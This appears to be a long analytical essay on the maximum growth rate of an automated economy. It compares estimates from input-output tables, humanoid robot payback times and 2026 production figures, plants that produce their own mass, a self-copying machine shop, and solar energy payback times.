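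The estimate of 0.59 does not include these results. It accounts for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Reducing the rates of 0.45 for solar with batteries and 0.50 for nuclear by the same proportion for delays gives roughly 0.4 per year, or a doubling in about 21 months. Binder similarly summarizes the electrified case as having doubling times closer to two years than one. For an economy that has to last more than a few doublings without burning coal, 21 months seems a better central figure than 1.2 years, unless power plants become much cheaper to build.

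### How much of the output people consume

All these rates except those in the last row of Binder's table assume that the owners reinvest everything. For that row he used a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate in that model is

g = (g_max − ρ) / η.

Here g_max is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount future consumption. The elasticity η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they grow richer. Binder's results correspond to a ρ of 10% and an η of 1.5, which lower the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles in 2.2 years.

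Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists that found a mean of 1.35. With the same discount rate, the economy doubles in 1.4 years if η is 1 and in 2.8 years if η is 2. The discount rate is high because Binder thinks an economy growing this fast might be unstable, and people who fear a catastrophe have less reason to save.

A simpler rule is that halving the reinvested share halves the growth rate. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which matches his rates before depletion and delays. Halving the growth rate of 0.59 would instead give 28 months.

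Whether anyone would save that much depends on people's choices. One reader doubted it, asking who would buy a car every other day if everything is produced because some person eventually wants it. Other readers replied that arms races and projects to remake the world have no natural limit. Binder answers that competition would push owners to reinvest. Suppose two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years. Competition is a good reason to expect some owners to reinvest heavily, though it would be a weaker one if rivals agreed to limit their growth or if one owner had no serious rivals.

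Vasco Grilo raised the same issue about Binder's calculations as a whole. He reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about them, and commented that they show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since a maximum growth rate describes only what the equipment could do.

### Changing the methods without new technology

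Using 2017 methods unchanged also makes the estimate too low in some ways. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, but in a machine economy labour would be cheap and interest rates high. Binder therefore did a second calculation in which industries can switch methods, but only to ones that exist or once existed. He also replaced his uniform delays with separate ones for each industry, shortened to the fastest build times anyone has demonstrated. With 2017 methods, emergency use and no allowance for depletion, the new delays give a starting rate of 0.68.

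| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with better-run plants, shorter-lived capital and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Without what exists only for human workers, plus the most comparable older methods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Also with all comparable older methods, better-run plants and shorter-lived capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

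From these results he concludes that the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling in four to eight months.

Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers. He went through the tables line by line and deleted items such as offices, staff meals and most personnel services. Some of the cuts are still guesses. Legal and accounting firms, for example, serve human employees but also do work an automated company would need, and Binder calls his split between the two crude. He also cut vehicles and industrial buildings by a uniform 10% to account for driver cabs, locker rooms and similar features.

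Binder used data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to estimate how much ordinary plants could gain by moving closer to best practice. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. A study by Bloom and colleagues (2019) attributes roughly a third of the differences between plants to management, research, information technology and workers' education, and Binder assumed that AI could supply all four. Outside manufacturing, he applied a flat gain of 10%. It is uncertain how much of the improvement would save capital and how much would save only labour, and he assumed an even split. The effect on growth is modest because saving labour that is already cheap gains little.

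Shorter-lived capital could add more to the growth rate, but the evidence for this is weaker. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later years are worth almost nothing compared with having more machines now. It would therefore be better to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. How much cheaper depends on the engineering of each kind of building and machine, and Binder had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimate this. Claude listed the main components of each capital good, judged which of them a designer could slim down, and chose one limit for each good on how much cheaper it could become. No measurements support these limits. Applied on their own, they would raise the rate from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, with about half the gain coming from buildings and other structures. Binder considers the individual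 limits rough estimates but has more confidence in the total, because most goods stay close to their present design.

Cheap robot labour would also make it worthwhile to use more workers and less machinery. Binder puts the cost of a robot worker, including computing, at about 8% of a present wage. Economists have measured how readily factories swap machines for workers when wages change slightly, so he had to extrapolate their results to a fall of more than 90%. In his model, half the industries cut their machinery and plant by more than half. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

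Old input-output tables provide a more concrete test of the same idea. With free labour, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per tonne of steel. Binder had the model select from the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, with modern robots doing the work. For most heavy industrial goods, it selected methods from the oldest tables. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough across those years to compare. For basic goods such as electricity and aluminium, he could compare physical quantities, and these comparisons give the rate of 1.12. For other goods, he had to allow for changes in the product or rely on inflation-adjusted sales, which are weaker evidence.

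These older methods once ran at full scale, unlike Claude's slimmed-down buildings. But a method from 1947 also depends on the suppliers of 1947, and the data are patchy. For that year, for example, Binder had to assume that each industry owned the same mix of equipment as in 1963. The rate of 1.12 is probably the best supported of the faster ones, and it is near the bottom of his range. Rates of 1.7 or more also require the doubtful steps to work.

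The second calculation also doesn't allow for running out of oil. In a version without human-only capital or services, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that switching to electricity from today's utility-scale solar panels lowers the maximum rate from 1.15 to 0.48. Even if energy were free, the rate would be only about 1.5, because steel, machine tools and other capital goods would then limit growth. The range of 1 to 2 therefore describes an economy that either burns fossil fuels or has far cheaper solar power, such as from the short-lived panels Binder later designed.

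Binder held machine size fixed throughout. One reader, an engineer, argued that this misses the largest gain, since most industrial processes run five times faster in a plant a fifth as large. He found some exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. He had earlier estimated that a miniature machine shop would have a doubling time of about five weeks.

### Averages, old plants and hidden bottlenecks

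Unlike the simple capital ratio, the growth rate computed from input-output tables does not depend on prices. If the price of machinery doubles, the figures for machinery change in every row and column where it appears, and the changes cancel out. The age of the data therefore matters only where production methods have changed since 2017.

Binder's capital figures, like those behind the factory ratio, understate the cost of replacing old plants. If a new plant again costs 1.5 times the book value of an average one with the same output, the growth rate falls by up to a third, from 0.79 to as low as about 0.53. Of the burdens in his table, only consumption lowers the rate by more.

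The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. It counts imported parts as if American industries made them by American methods, even parts that no American factory produces.

Averaging within industries is another problem. The purchase data cover 398 industries, but the capital data cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry is assigned its group's ratio of capital to output. A chip factory therefore appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics plant. Overall, coarser data seem to make growth look slower. Binder's rate for the United States is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. But averaging over a broad group can still hide a product that is unusually hard to expand.

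Readers worried most about chips. djbinder pointed out that chips are a small share of the capital stock, and argued that an economy could make up for long waits for equipment by starting with a larger chip industry. He also conceded that he had not investigated this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". One reader suggested that only the most advanced chips, which depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, would be hard to scale up.

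Cost alone is unlikely to make chips the limit on growth. The whole electronics sector makes up 6.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so if electronics plants needed twice as much capital as the tables show, the economy would need about 6% more capital in total. It would be more serious if chip factories were very slow to build, or if only a few firms knew how to make an essential machine, and neither problem would show up in dollar averages.

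Robots themselves contain such a part, the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the supply of reducers currently limits the production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Binder's model counts reducers only by their dollar value, as part of machinery. A shortage of them would delay the early years of growth, but it would lower the maximum rate only if the factories that make reducers took unusually long to reproduce themselves.

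## Estimates from robot prices and the value of robot work

Some estimates leave the rest of industry aside and start with a single humanoid robot. If the robot can do a person's job, its work is worth roughly what the person would have earned. Dividing its price by the yearly value of that work gives a payback time:

payback time = price / (hourly wage × hours worked per year × output relative to a person).

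Davidson and Hadshar begin with an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night works three times as many hours, and they assume that AI directs it well enough to double its hourly output, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. They estimate that today's humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000. A $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

Binder's simpler estimate, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to mass-produce and works all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour. The robot would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

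The two yearly values are within 10% of each other, so nearly all of the gap between five months and six weeks comes from the price of the robot. The match is somewhat coincidental. If a worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, Davidson and Hadshar's wage is only $20 an hour, and their robot is idle for almost a third of the year, but their doubling of output makes up for both.

### Varying the hours, output and wage

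| Assumptions | Yearly value of work | Payback at $30,000 | Payback at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder ($30 an hour, 8,760 hours, a person's output) | $263,000 | 1.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar ($20 an hour, 6,000 hours, twice a person's output) | $240,000 | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| Binder, but half a person's output | $131,000 | 2.7 months | 9 months |
| Binder, but $10 an hour | $88,000 | 4 months | 14 months |
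| Binder, but 2,000 hours | $60,000 | 6 months | 20 months |
| All three changes together | $10,000 | 3 years | 10 years |

Working hours make a large difference because a full-time worker works less than a quarter of the hours in a year. But a robot can only generate revenue at night if the plant around it is running too.

The doubled output is at the top of what the evidence on manual work supports. Davidson and Hadshar take it from a study in which workers one standard deviation above the median produce twice as much as the median worker, and those two standard deviations above produce seven times as much. Using the sevenfold figure would cut their payback time to six weeks. But other studies they cite, of mostly manual jobs, imply that even workers three standard deviations above the average produce only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much.

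Binder calls his $30 an hour conservative, since employers also pay for benefits, breaks, management and safety. But his six-week payback time leaves out the cost of the computer that directs the robot. By his figures, a robot running nonstop needs about a thirtieth of a $425,000 server, which adds $14,000 to the price and lengthens the payback time to two months. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of repairs, and a robot that breaks down before the payback time ends never pays for itself.

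### Why a robot's payback time is not a doubling time

The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it and for the suppliers' factories, because manufacturers spread the cost of a plant over everything it will make in about ten years. If the number of robots is to double in a year, those plants have to double as well, and one year's output has to cover the cost of the new ones.

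Davidson and Hadshar correct for this by multiplying the charge by the number of years over which owners normally pay off a plant, divided by the doubling time. If owners normally take ten years and the doubling time is one year, the charge rises tenfold. The paper does not say how much of the robot's $100,000 cost comes from this charge. If it is $20,000, a one-year doubling time raises the charge to $200,000 and the robot's total cost to $280,000, which is more than the $240,000 it earns in that year. With a doubling time of about 13 months, the robot's earnings would just cover its cost.

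| Share of the robot's price that pays for plants | Davidson and Hadshar's robot | Binder's robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 5 months | 1.4 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 9 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 13 months |

The correction affects the cheaper robot more, because its faster doubling leaves less time to pay for the plants. This narrows the gap between the two versions from a factor of more than three to about two.

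Davidson and Hadshar argue that a two-year doubling would be affordable because, by their figures, the robot would earn six times what it earns in five months, while the charge would be only five times as high. Two years is actually 4.8 times five months, but earnings would still roughly match the cost even if the whole price went toward plants, as in the bottom row of the table, so two years is a cautious figure. They also reject five months because builders would have to put up factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which they describe as a 50-fold speed-up.

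Together, the two corrections bring the estimates to one or two years. The paper also notes that AI would replace the engineers and managers who now help to make robots. If those people account for half the cost, the doubling time halves, to about a year or less. The paper treats this method as less reliable than its estimate from factory values. Its main text puts the doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years".

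In the manufacturing figures given earlier, a worker earning $70,000 uses about $370,000 of buildings and machinery. Those would still need copying even if robots cost nothing, which is why Binder finds a payback time of six weeks for a robot but a doubling time of about a year for the economy.

Another difficulty is that wages would fall as robots multiplied. The first thousand robots could earn $30 an hour, but a billion could not, because their owners would undercut each other. A $30,000 robot that lasts five years costs about 70 cents per hour of work, before power, computing and repairs. If competition pushed the wage down to $1 an hour, the robot would earn $8,760 a year and take 3.4 years to pay for itself. That is 30 times as long as at $30 an hour, even though robots could build things just as fast.

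In the early years, however, physical goods might become more expensive. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and more people might go to work in factories while the boom lasted. A six-week payback is a good reason to expect such a boom, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the economy could grow once it was under way.

### Robots on sale in 2026

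On price alone, Binder's $30,000 already looks high. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 167,600 yuan, or about $24,000, in the first nine months of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports a gross margin of 62.9% on them, which implies that each cost about $9,000 to make. Across the whole market, the research firm IDC counted around 18,000 humanoids and $440 million of revenue in 2025, or about $24,000 each, according to CGTN's *China leads the global humanoid robot rise in 2025* (2026).

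But many of these machines are small. Unitree's child-sized G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that the market leader AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and described it as barely as dexterous as a toddler. He expects mass production to cut the cost. If each doubling of output lowers it by 20%, as happened with solar energy, a thousandfold increase in output would bring it to about $10,000.

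Few of the robots do the work that the payback calculations assume. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, though "commercial" may well include some of what Counterpoint calls entertainment. According to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026), Unitree's robots are used mainly for shows and research and are not yet used in production on a large scale.

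Tesla was building several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week by September, but the hands broke, suppliers could not keep up and the AI did not generalise to new tasks (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later, Elon Musk moved customer deliveries to late 2027, citing problems with the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The Fremont production line is meant to reach a million robots a year, and Musk expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

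Nobody sells a robot that can do everything a manual worker does, so its price is still unknown. Today's prices show that a roughly human-shaped body of metal, motors and batteries need not cost $100,000, though good hands may still be expensive.

### How fast production could rise

Humanoid production is growing very quickly from a tiny base. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that IDC counted almost 25,000, a fivefold rise. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 for China alone. The first two counts imply that output doubles every five or six months.

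In its April 2026 study of robot supply, Epoch AI found the same six-month doubling for 2022 to 2025, but considered it probably anomalous because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. It put more trust in the trends for robots with established uses. Production of four-legged robots doubled every 10 months, drone production every 33 months, and robotic arm production about every eight years.

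Epoch AI used wartime production to estimate how fast robot output could grow after a sudden surge in demand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as high. Drone production now grows about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.8-fold, or a doubling every 14 months. Across the mature robot types, Epoch AI estimates doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

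It then estimated that the supply of reducers currently limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers each year. Dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand.

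If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks reducer supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Allowing also for the time needed to build factories, it considers 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

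These figures don't measure self-replication because the study assumes human engineers and factory workers throughout. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which it predicts would speed things up after the first few waves of production. The robot makers would also get their steel, power and machine tools from a far larger economy. At $30,000 each, ten million humanoids would cost $300 billion, about a quarter of one percent of world output, so the industry could double several times before its suppliers had to double too.

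### Drexler's objection to humanoids

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks it is wrong to picture humanoids replacing workers one by one. In *Toward deep automation*, he points out that simpler machines already perform most of the actions in a factory, and that people do what is left. He sees replacing those people with humanoids as a costly, clumsy and slow retrofit. As an example of the cost, he cites a robot hand priced at €110,000 in 2022, including installation, training and support.

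Suppose making a product takes 1,000 motions. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make complete products, or each product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion. If all the machines move at the same speed, both arrangements finish the same number of products per hour. But if a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar spent on machines.

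The numbers are only illustrative, and bottling plants and car factories already work largely this way, so they could not achieve a thousandfold gain. The argument is stronger for machinery that manufacturers now build in small batches. An economy that doubled every year or two would need enormous numbers of the same motors and machine tools, and Drexler expects that it would then be worth mass-producing the machines used for mass production. The obstacle is designing all those special devices, which he thinks AI will do. His evidence so far is slight. A Chinese company told the BBC that AI had helped it cut the cost of a chess-playing robot arm to $1,000, when it had feared a price of around $40,000.

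Binder accepts part of this. He says that self-driving vehicles would make deliveries more efficiently than humanoid drivers, and he uses humanoids as a lower bound because a capable enough one could certainly replace a person. That is a sound defence of his labour costs. But if Drexler is right, the robot's payback time is still not a reliable guide to growth, because most of the machines doing the work would not be what people call robots.

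## Factories that produce their own mass

A plant can also be compared with its product by weight, which avoids using wages and prices. Many plants produce their own weight in product within months. Factories, robots and power plants consist of such products, including steel, glass, cable and motors. So a complete set of plants, able to make every material and part it contains, could produce a second set in months. A plant's own-mass time is its weight divided by the weight of its yearly output.

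The whole set of factories copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar likewise doubt that any single robot will make another on its own. They expect many factories whose machines make parts for machines that make parts for further machines.

### Shulman's estimate

The independent researcher Carl Shulman argued for doubling times of months in two interviews. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), he told Dwarkesh Patel his argument, starting from the weight of cars. The industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and he said the same weight of robots would be enough for a billion human-sized ones. At 1.5 tonnes a car, that is 90 kg per robot.

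A billion robots would weigh about as much as the cars built in a year, but they would cost more to make. By Shulman's figures, the car industry earns about $2 trillion a year, so the robots would have to sell for $2,000 each to match that. Unitree's humanoids, some of them child-sized, cost about $9,000 to make. Shulman granted that a kilogram of robot is worth more than a kilogram of car, and expected AI to remove most of the wage bill. But Epoch AI found precision reducers in short supply, and there would be enough for only one in 2,000 of his robots.

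For the factories, he switched from weight to cost. A $50,000 robot could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year and pay for itself in months. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he allowed for the cost of factories to rise tenfold if everything had to double in one year, but he expected mass production, new technology and the removal of human labour to cut costs at least tenfold. That would bring the doubling time below a year, and later to months. The result depends on the tenfold saving, which he supported with general reasons but no calculation.

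Shulman added figures for chips in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024). A $30,000 AI chip that did the work of a professional earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. The chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and $70 billion of yearly revenue. If one year's sales had to pay for the plant as well, and the chip's price rose in proportion, the chip would cost about $73,000 and still pay for itself in a month. Shulman's shortest doubling time, one month for energy, assumes that solar panels improve by roughly another factor of ten.

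The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated organisms double more slowly than simple ones. Some microbes take less than a day and mice perhaps a couple of months, while human populations grow by about 4% a year at best. An economy that has to make computer chips might therefore take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food and learning. Farm chickens, which have unlimited feed and don't have to spend energy looking for it, far outgrow wild adults in six weeks. People need years of training, but a trained AI can be copied.

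The point about learning is convincing. The chicken is a weaker comparison, because it eats grain that others grow, while a machine economy has to make its own steel and glass from rock. Later in the interview, Shulman conceded that if robots and solar panels were already near the limits of their technology, one could argue for a doubling time of one year, or even two or four. Those times are close to the figures from capital ratios and input-output tables, so his estimate of months is mostly a forecast of technical progress.

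### Weighing an aluminium smelter

Companies rarely publish the weight of a whole plant, so it is hard to check how quickly real plants produce their own weight in output. One of Binder's designs is detailed enough to estimate this. For his fast-growing solar power system, he had Claude size the lightest aluminium smelting cell that would last a year. The cell is a steel tank on a concrete pad, in which an electric current separates aluminium from its ore in a bath of molten salt. Embodied energy, in the last column, is all the energy used to make a thing, from raw material to finished product.

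| Part of the cell | Weight (tonnes) | Embodied energy (gigajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete pad | 86 | 71 |
| Carbon blocks | 45 | 1,570 |
| Steel shell and supports | 27 | 360 |
| Firebrick lining | 25 | 74 |
| Molten salt | 14 | 210 |
| Aluminium conductors | 4 | 327 |
| Other electrical parts | 0.5 | 22 |
| Whole cell | 202 | 2,630 |

The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. Dividing 202 by 810 gives an own-mass time of three months.

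The time is much shorter if we compare embodied energy, the energy used to make something, instead of mass. Aluminium embodies 76 megajoules per kilogram, while the cell averages only 13, largely because concrete takes so little energy to make. The cell therefore needs only 16 days to produce aluminium that embodies as much energy as the cell itself. It needs two days to produce as much aluminium as it contains, which is just 4.3 tonnes.

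At the end of any of these periods there is still only one cell, and a pile of aluminium. The cell's weight also leaves out the materials it uses up. Its carbon blocks react with the oxygen in the ore, which requires at least a third of a tonne of carbon for each tonne of metal. That comes to 270 tonnes of carbon a year, more than the cell weighs, and other plants have to make it.

Existing smelters are less lean than this design. Binder's energy figure for today's American aluminium industry is 38 days instead of 16.

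A factory that makes machinery is a better test than a smelter, though the available figures are in dollars. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes a 1981 plant in which the Japanese company Fanuc used robots to make robots. The plant cost $38 million, and Fanuc expected about $70 million of output in the first year, so output would match the cost of the plant in six and a half months. But those sales also had to cover whatever Fanuc bought from its suppliers, and the $38 million does not include the suppliers' own plants.

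### Why a chain of plants takes longer

Metal has to go through several plants before it becomes a machine, and each of them has to be copied too. Take a chain of three, in which every plant handles its own weight in three months:

| Plant | Weight | Output per year | Own-mass time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes of metal | 3 months |
| Parts plant | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes of parts | 3 months |
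| Assembly plant | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes of machines | 3 months |
| All three | 300 tonnes | 400 tonnes of machines | 9 months |

The three outputs add up to 1,200 tonnes because the same 400 tonnes are counted three times. Only finished machines enlarge the chain, so the chain needs nine months to produce its own weight. If new machines start work immediately, it doubles in a little over six months.

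Waste makes it slower. If the parts plant cuts away half the metal, the smelter has to be twice as big. The chain then weighs 400 tonnes and needs a year. In general,

T = r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + r₃T₃ + …,

where T is the own-mass time of the whole chain, T₁ is that of the first plant, and r₁ is the number of tonnes that plant turns out for each tonne of finished machinery.

The multipliers can be very large or very small. Copper mines process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, so an excavator that moves its own weight in rock every day needs about 200 days to dig up its own weight in copper. Chip factories have a very long own-mass time because they are huge compared with the weight of the chips they ship, but a machine contains only a few grams of chips. A kilogram of steel, a kilogram of motor and a kilogram of chip require such different amounts of plant that a single average for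 "machinery" means little.

Binder's payback times for American industries show how much the chain matters. The payback time is 18 days for the steel industry and 29 days for machine-tool makers when each is counted in its own product, but more than ten months for all the industries growing together. So it is quite possible that most plants produce their own mass within weeks or months while the economy as a whole takes about a year.

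### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

The time machinery takes to produce its own mass also depends on its size. Suppose an engineer shrinks a lathe and the part it is cutting to a fifth of their length, width and height, and keeps the cutting edge moving at the same speed. Each cut is a fifth as deep and a fifth as wide, so the lathe removes metal at 1/25 of the old rate. But the part contains only 1/125 as much metal, so the job takes a fifth of the time.

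Shrinking a machine's dimensions by any factor N reduces its rate of work by N² and its weight by N³, so it handles its own weight N times faster. A robot arm also gains this speedup, because it moves at the same speed over distances N times shorter. Cutting forces fall by N² too, as does the cross-section of the parts that bear them, so a small lathe bends no more in proportion to its size than a large one.

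*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* states the rule in terms of mass. For a given design, replication time should vary with the cube root of mass, so a machine a thousand times lighter would copy itself ten times faster. Davidson and Hadshar add that small objects have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material faster. Advocates of molecular manufacturing extend this reasoning down to the size of molecules.

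### A machine shop that copies itself

Carl Feynman, the engineer who criticised Binder for holding machine size fixed, had already worked out a design in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kg. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI in a distant data centre directs the work. The owner feeds in 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about a month later the machine has produced a second shed and a can of scrap.

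To estimate the time, Feynman began with an ordinary machine shop. He took the price of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. The result was that one machinist would need about a year to build another such shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then adjusted the year in three steps:

| Shop | Time to make one copy |
|---|---|
| Full size, one human machinist | 1 year |
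| Robot that works around the clock (four times the hours) | 3 months |
| Robot half as quick as a person | 6 months |
| Everything a fifth of the size | 5 weeks |

Shrinking accounts for a factor of five and automation for a factor of two. If each shed copies itself every five weeks, one shed becomes about a thousand in a year.

Feynman's full-size shop would weigh 6,250 kg, according to his replies in the comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. One person would therefore have to make about 3 kg of finished machinery an hour, starting from castings. That looks optimistic, because his prices come from companies that build machine tools with much larger and more specialised equipment, and a worker with a dozen general-purpose tools would take longer to do the same job. Feynman acknowledged that the five weeks would be too short if he had overlooked any such equipment, but he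 thought he had included all the machines that matter.

Running the shop day and night may also be difficult. One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Runs of six hours or more without human help became common, but some machining cells still needed frequent attention. Another commenter asked whether each generation would be less precise than the last. Feynman answered that toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones between 1750 and 1840, and that the sheds could apply these methods in every generation. The sheds would need these methods because parts a fifth of the size require tolerances five times finer.

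### What does not shrink

Some of the equipment in the shed works less well when it is small. Cutting a kilogram of steel takes about the same energy at any size, so a shop that works five times faster needs five times as much power per kilogram of equipment. Feynman noted that its electric motors would have to be larger in proportion. A small oven also loses heat faster because it has more surface for its volume. Feynman thought neither problem was serious, in the oven's case because the oven is small compared with the rest of the shop.

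Power supply is a bigger problem. The shed draws 3 kilowatts continuously, or 50 kilowatt-hours over five weeks for each kilogram of new machinery. That is about 14 times what Binder counts for making a kilogram of steel. Feynman proposed wind turbines and wrote that their output rises with the fifth power of their height. A commenter corrected the exponent to about 2.4. With that exponent, a turbine a fifth as tall and 125 times lighter yields about 2.5 times as much power per kilogram, half of what the faster shop needs.

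Steel mills can't shrink much, because a small batch of molten steel cools too quickly. Feynman guessed that the smallest practical batch is a cubic metre, enough for 100 sheds, and that one mill could supply 15,000 sheds. The sheds therefore still depend on full-sized industry. If the mill took three months to produce its own weight, the mill and the sheds together would need more than four months to produce theirs, even without counting mines, power plants or the electronics that the sheds cannot make.

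Computing may be the largest cost that Feynman left out. The small robot moves five times as fast as a full-sized one, so the AI has to make five times as many decisions an hour for a shop that weighs 1/125 as much. By Binder's figures, a full-sized robot working nonstop needs about $14,000 worth of server, so the small one would need about $70,000 worth to run 50 kg of machine tools. The figure could be much lower, since a machinist spends much of the day waiting for cuts to finish, and Feynman planned to run the AI sparingly then. But the computing would still have to double every five weeks along with the sheds.

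## Energy payback as a limit on growth

Feynman's sheds would need a power supply that doubled every five weeks along with them, as would any other industry that copied itself at that rate. Building a power plant takes energy, which has to come from the plants already running. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's paper cited payback time as a reason to doubt that robots could double in days or weeks. If solar panels take a year to yield enough energy for another set of panels, a solar-powered factory can't copy itself every week, however fast its robots work. Another reader answered that no physical law requires the panels to take a year. Both points are correct, so the limit on growth depends on how short the payback time could become.

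### Energy return and service life

Energy analysts often quote a related figure, the energy return on investment. It is the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy that people spend on building and running it. Nearly all of a solar panel's energy cost comes before it starts work, so

energy return = service life / payback time.

A panel that pays back its energy in one year and lasts 30 years returns 30 times the energy used to make it. This ratio is a good measure of how much energy a stable society would have left over, but not of how fast the panels could multiply.

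Suppose the owners of a field of panels turn all its energy into new panels. Let T be the payback time, L the service life and n the number of panels they install per year. If the field grows at a rate g, the number of panels still working is n × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g. Each yields enough energy for 1/T of a new panel a year, so together they can supply the n new panels only if

gT = 1 − e^(−gL).

The right side is always below 1, so g can't exceed 1/T. With a payback time of one year, the equation gives:

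| Service life | Energy return | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | never |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.80 | 10.4 months |
| 3 years | 3 | 0.94 | 8.8 months |
| 5 years | 5 | 0.99 | 8.4 months |
| 30 years | 30 | 1.00 | 8.3 months |

Extending the panels' service life from five years to 30 multiplies their energy return by six but shortens the doubling time by only about two days, because hardly any panels in such a fast-growing field are more than five years old. If shortening a panel's life from 30 years to five halved the energy needed to build it, its energy return would drop from 30 to 10, but the field would double in four months instead of eight.

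### Payback times of present power sources

Solar panels now take about a year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a review of solar data from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. The report gives a service life of about 20 years, so a panel generates about 20 times the energy used to make it.

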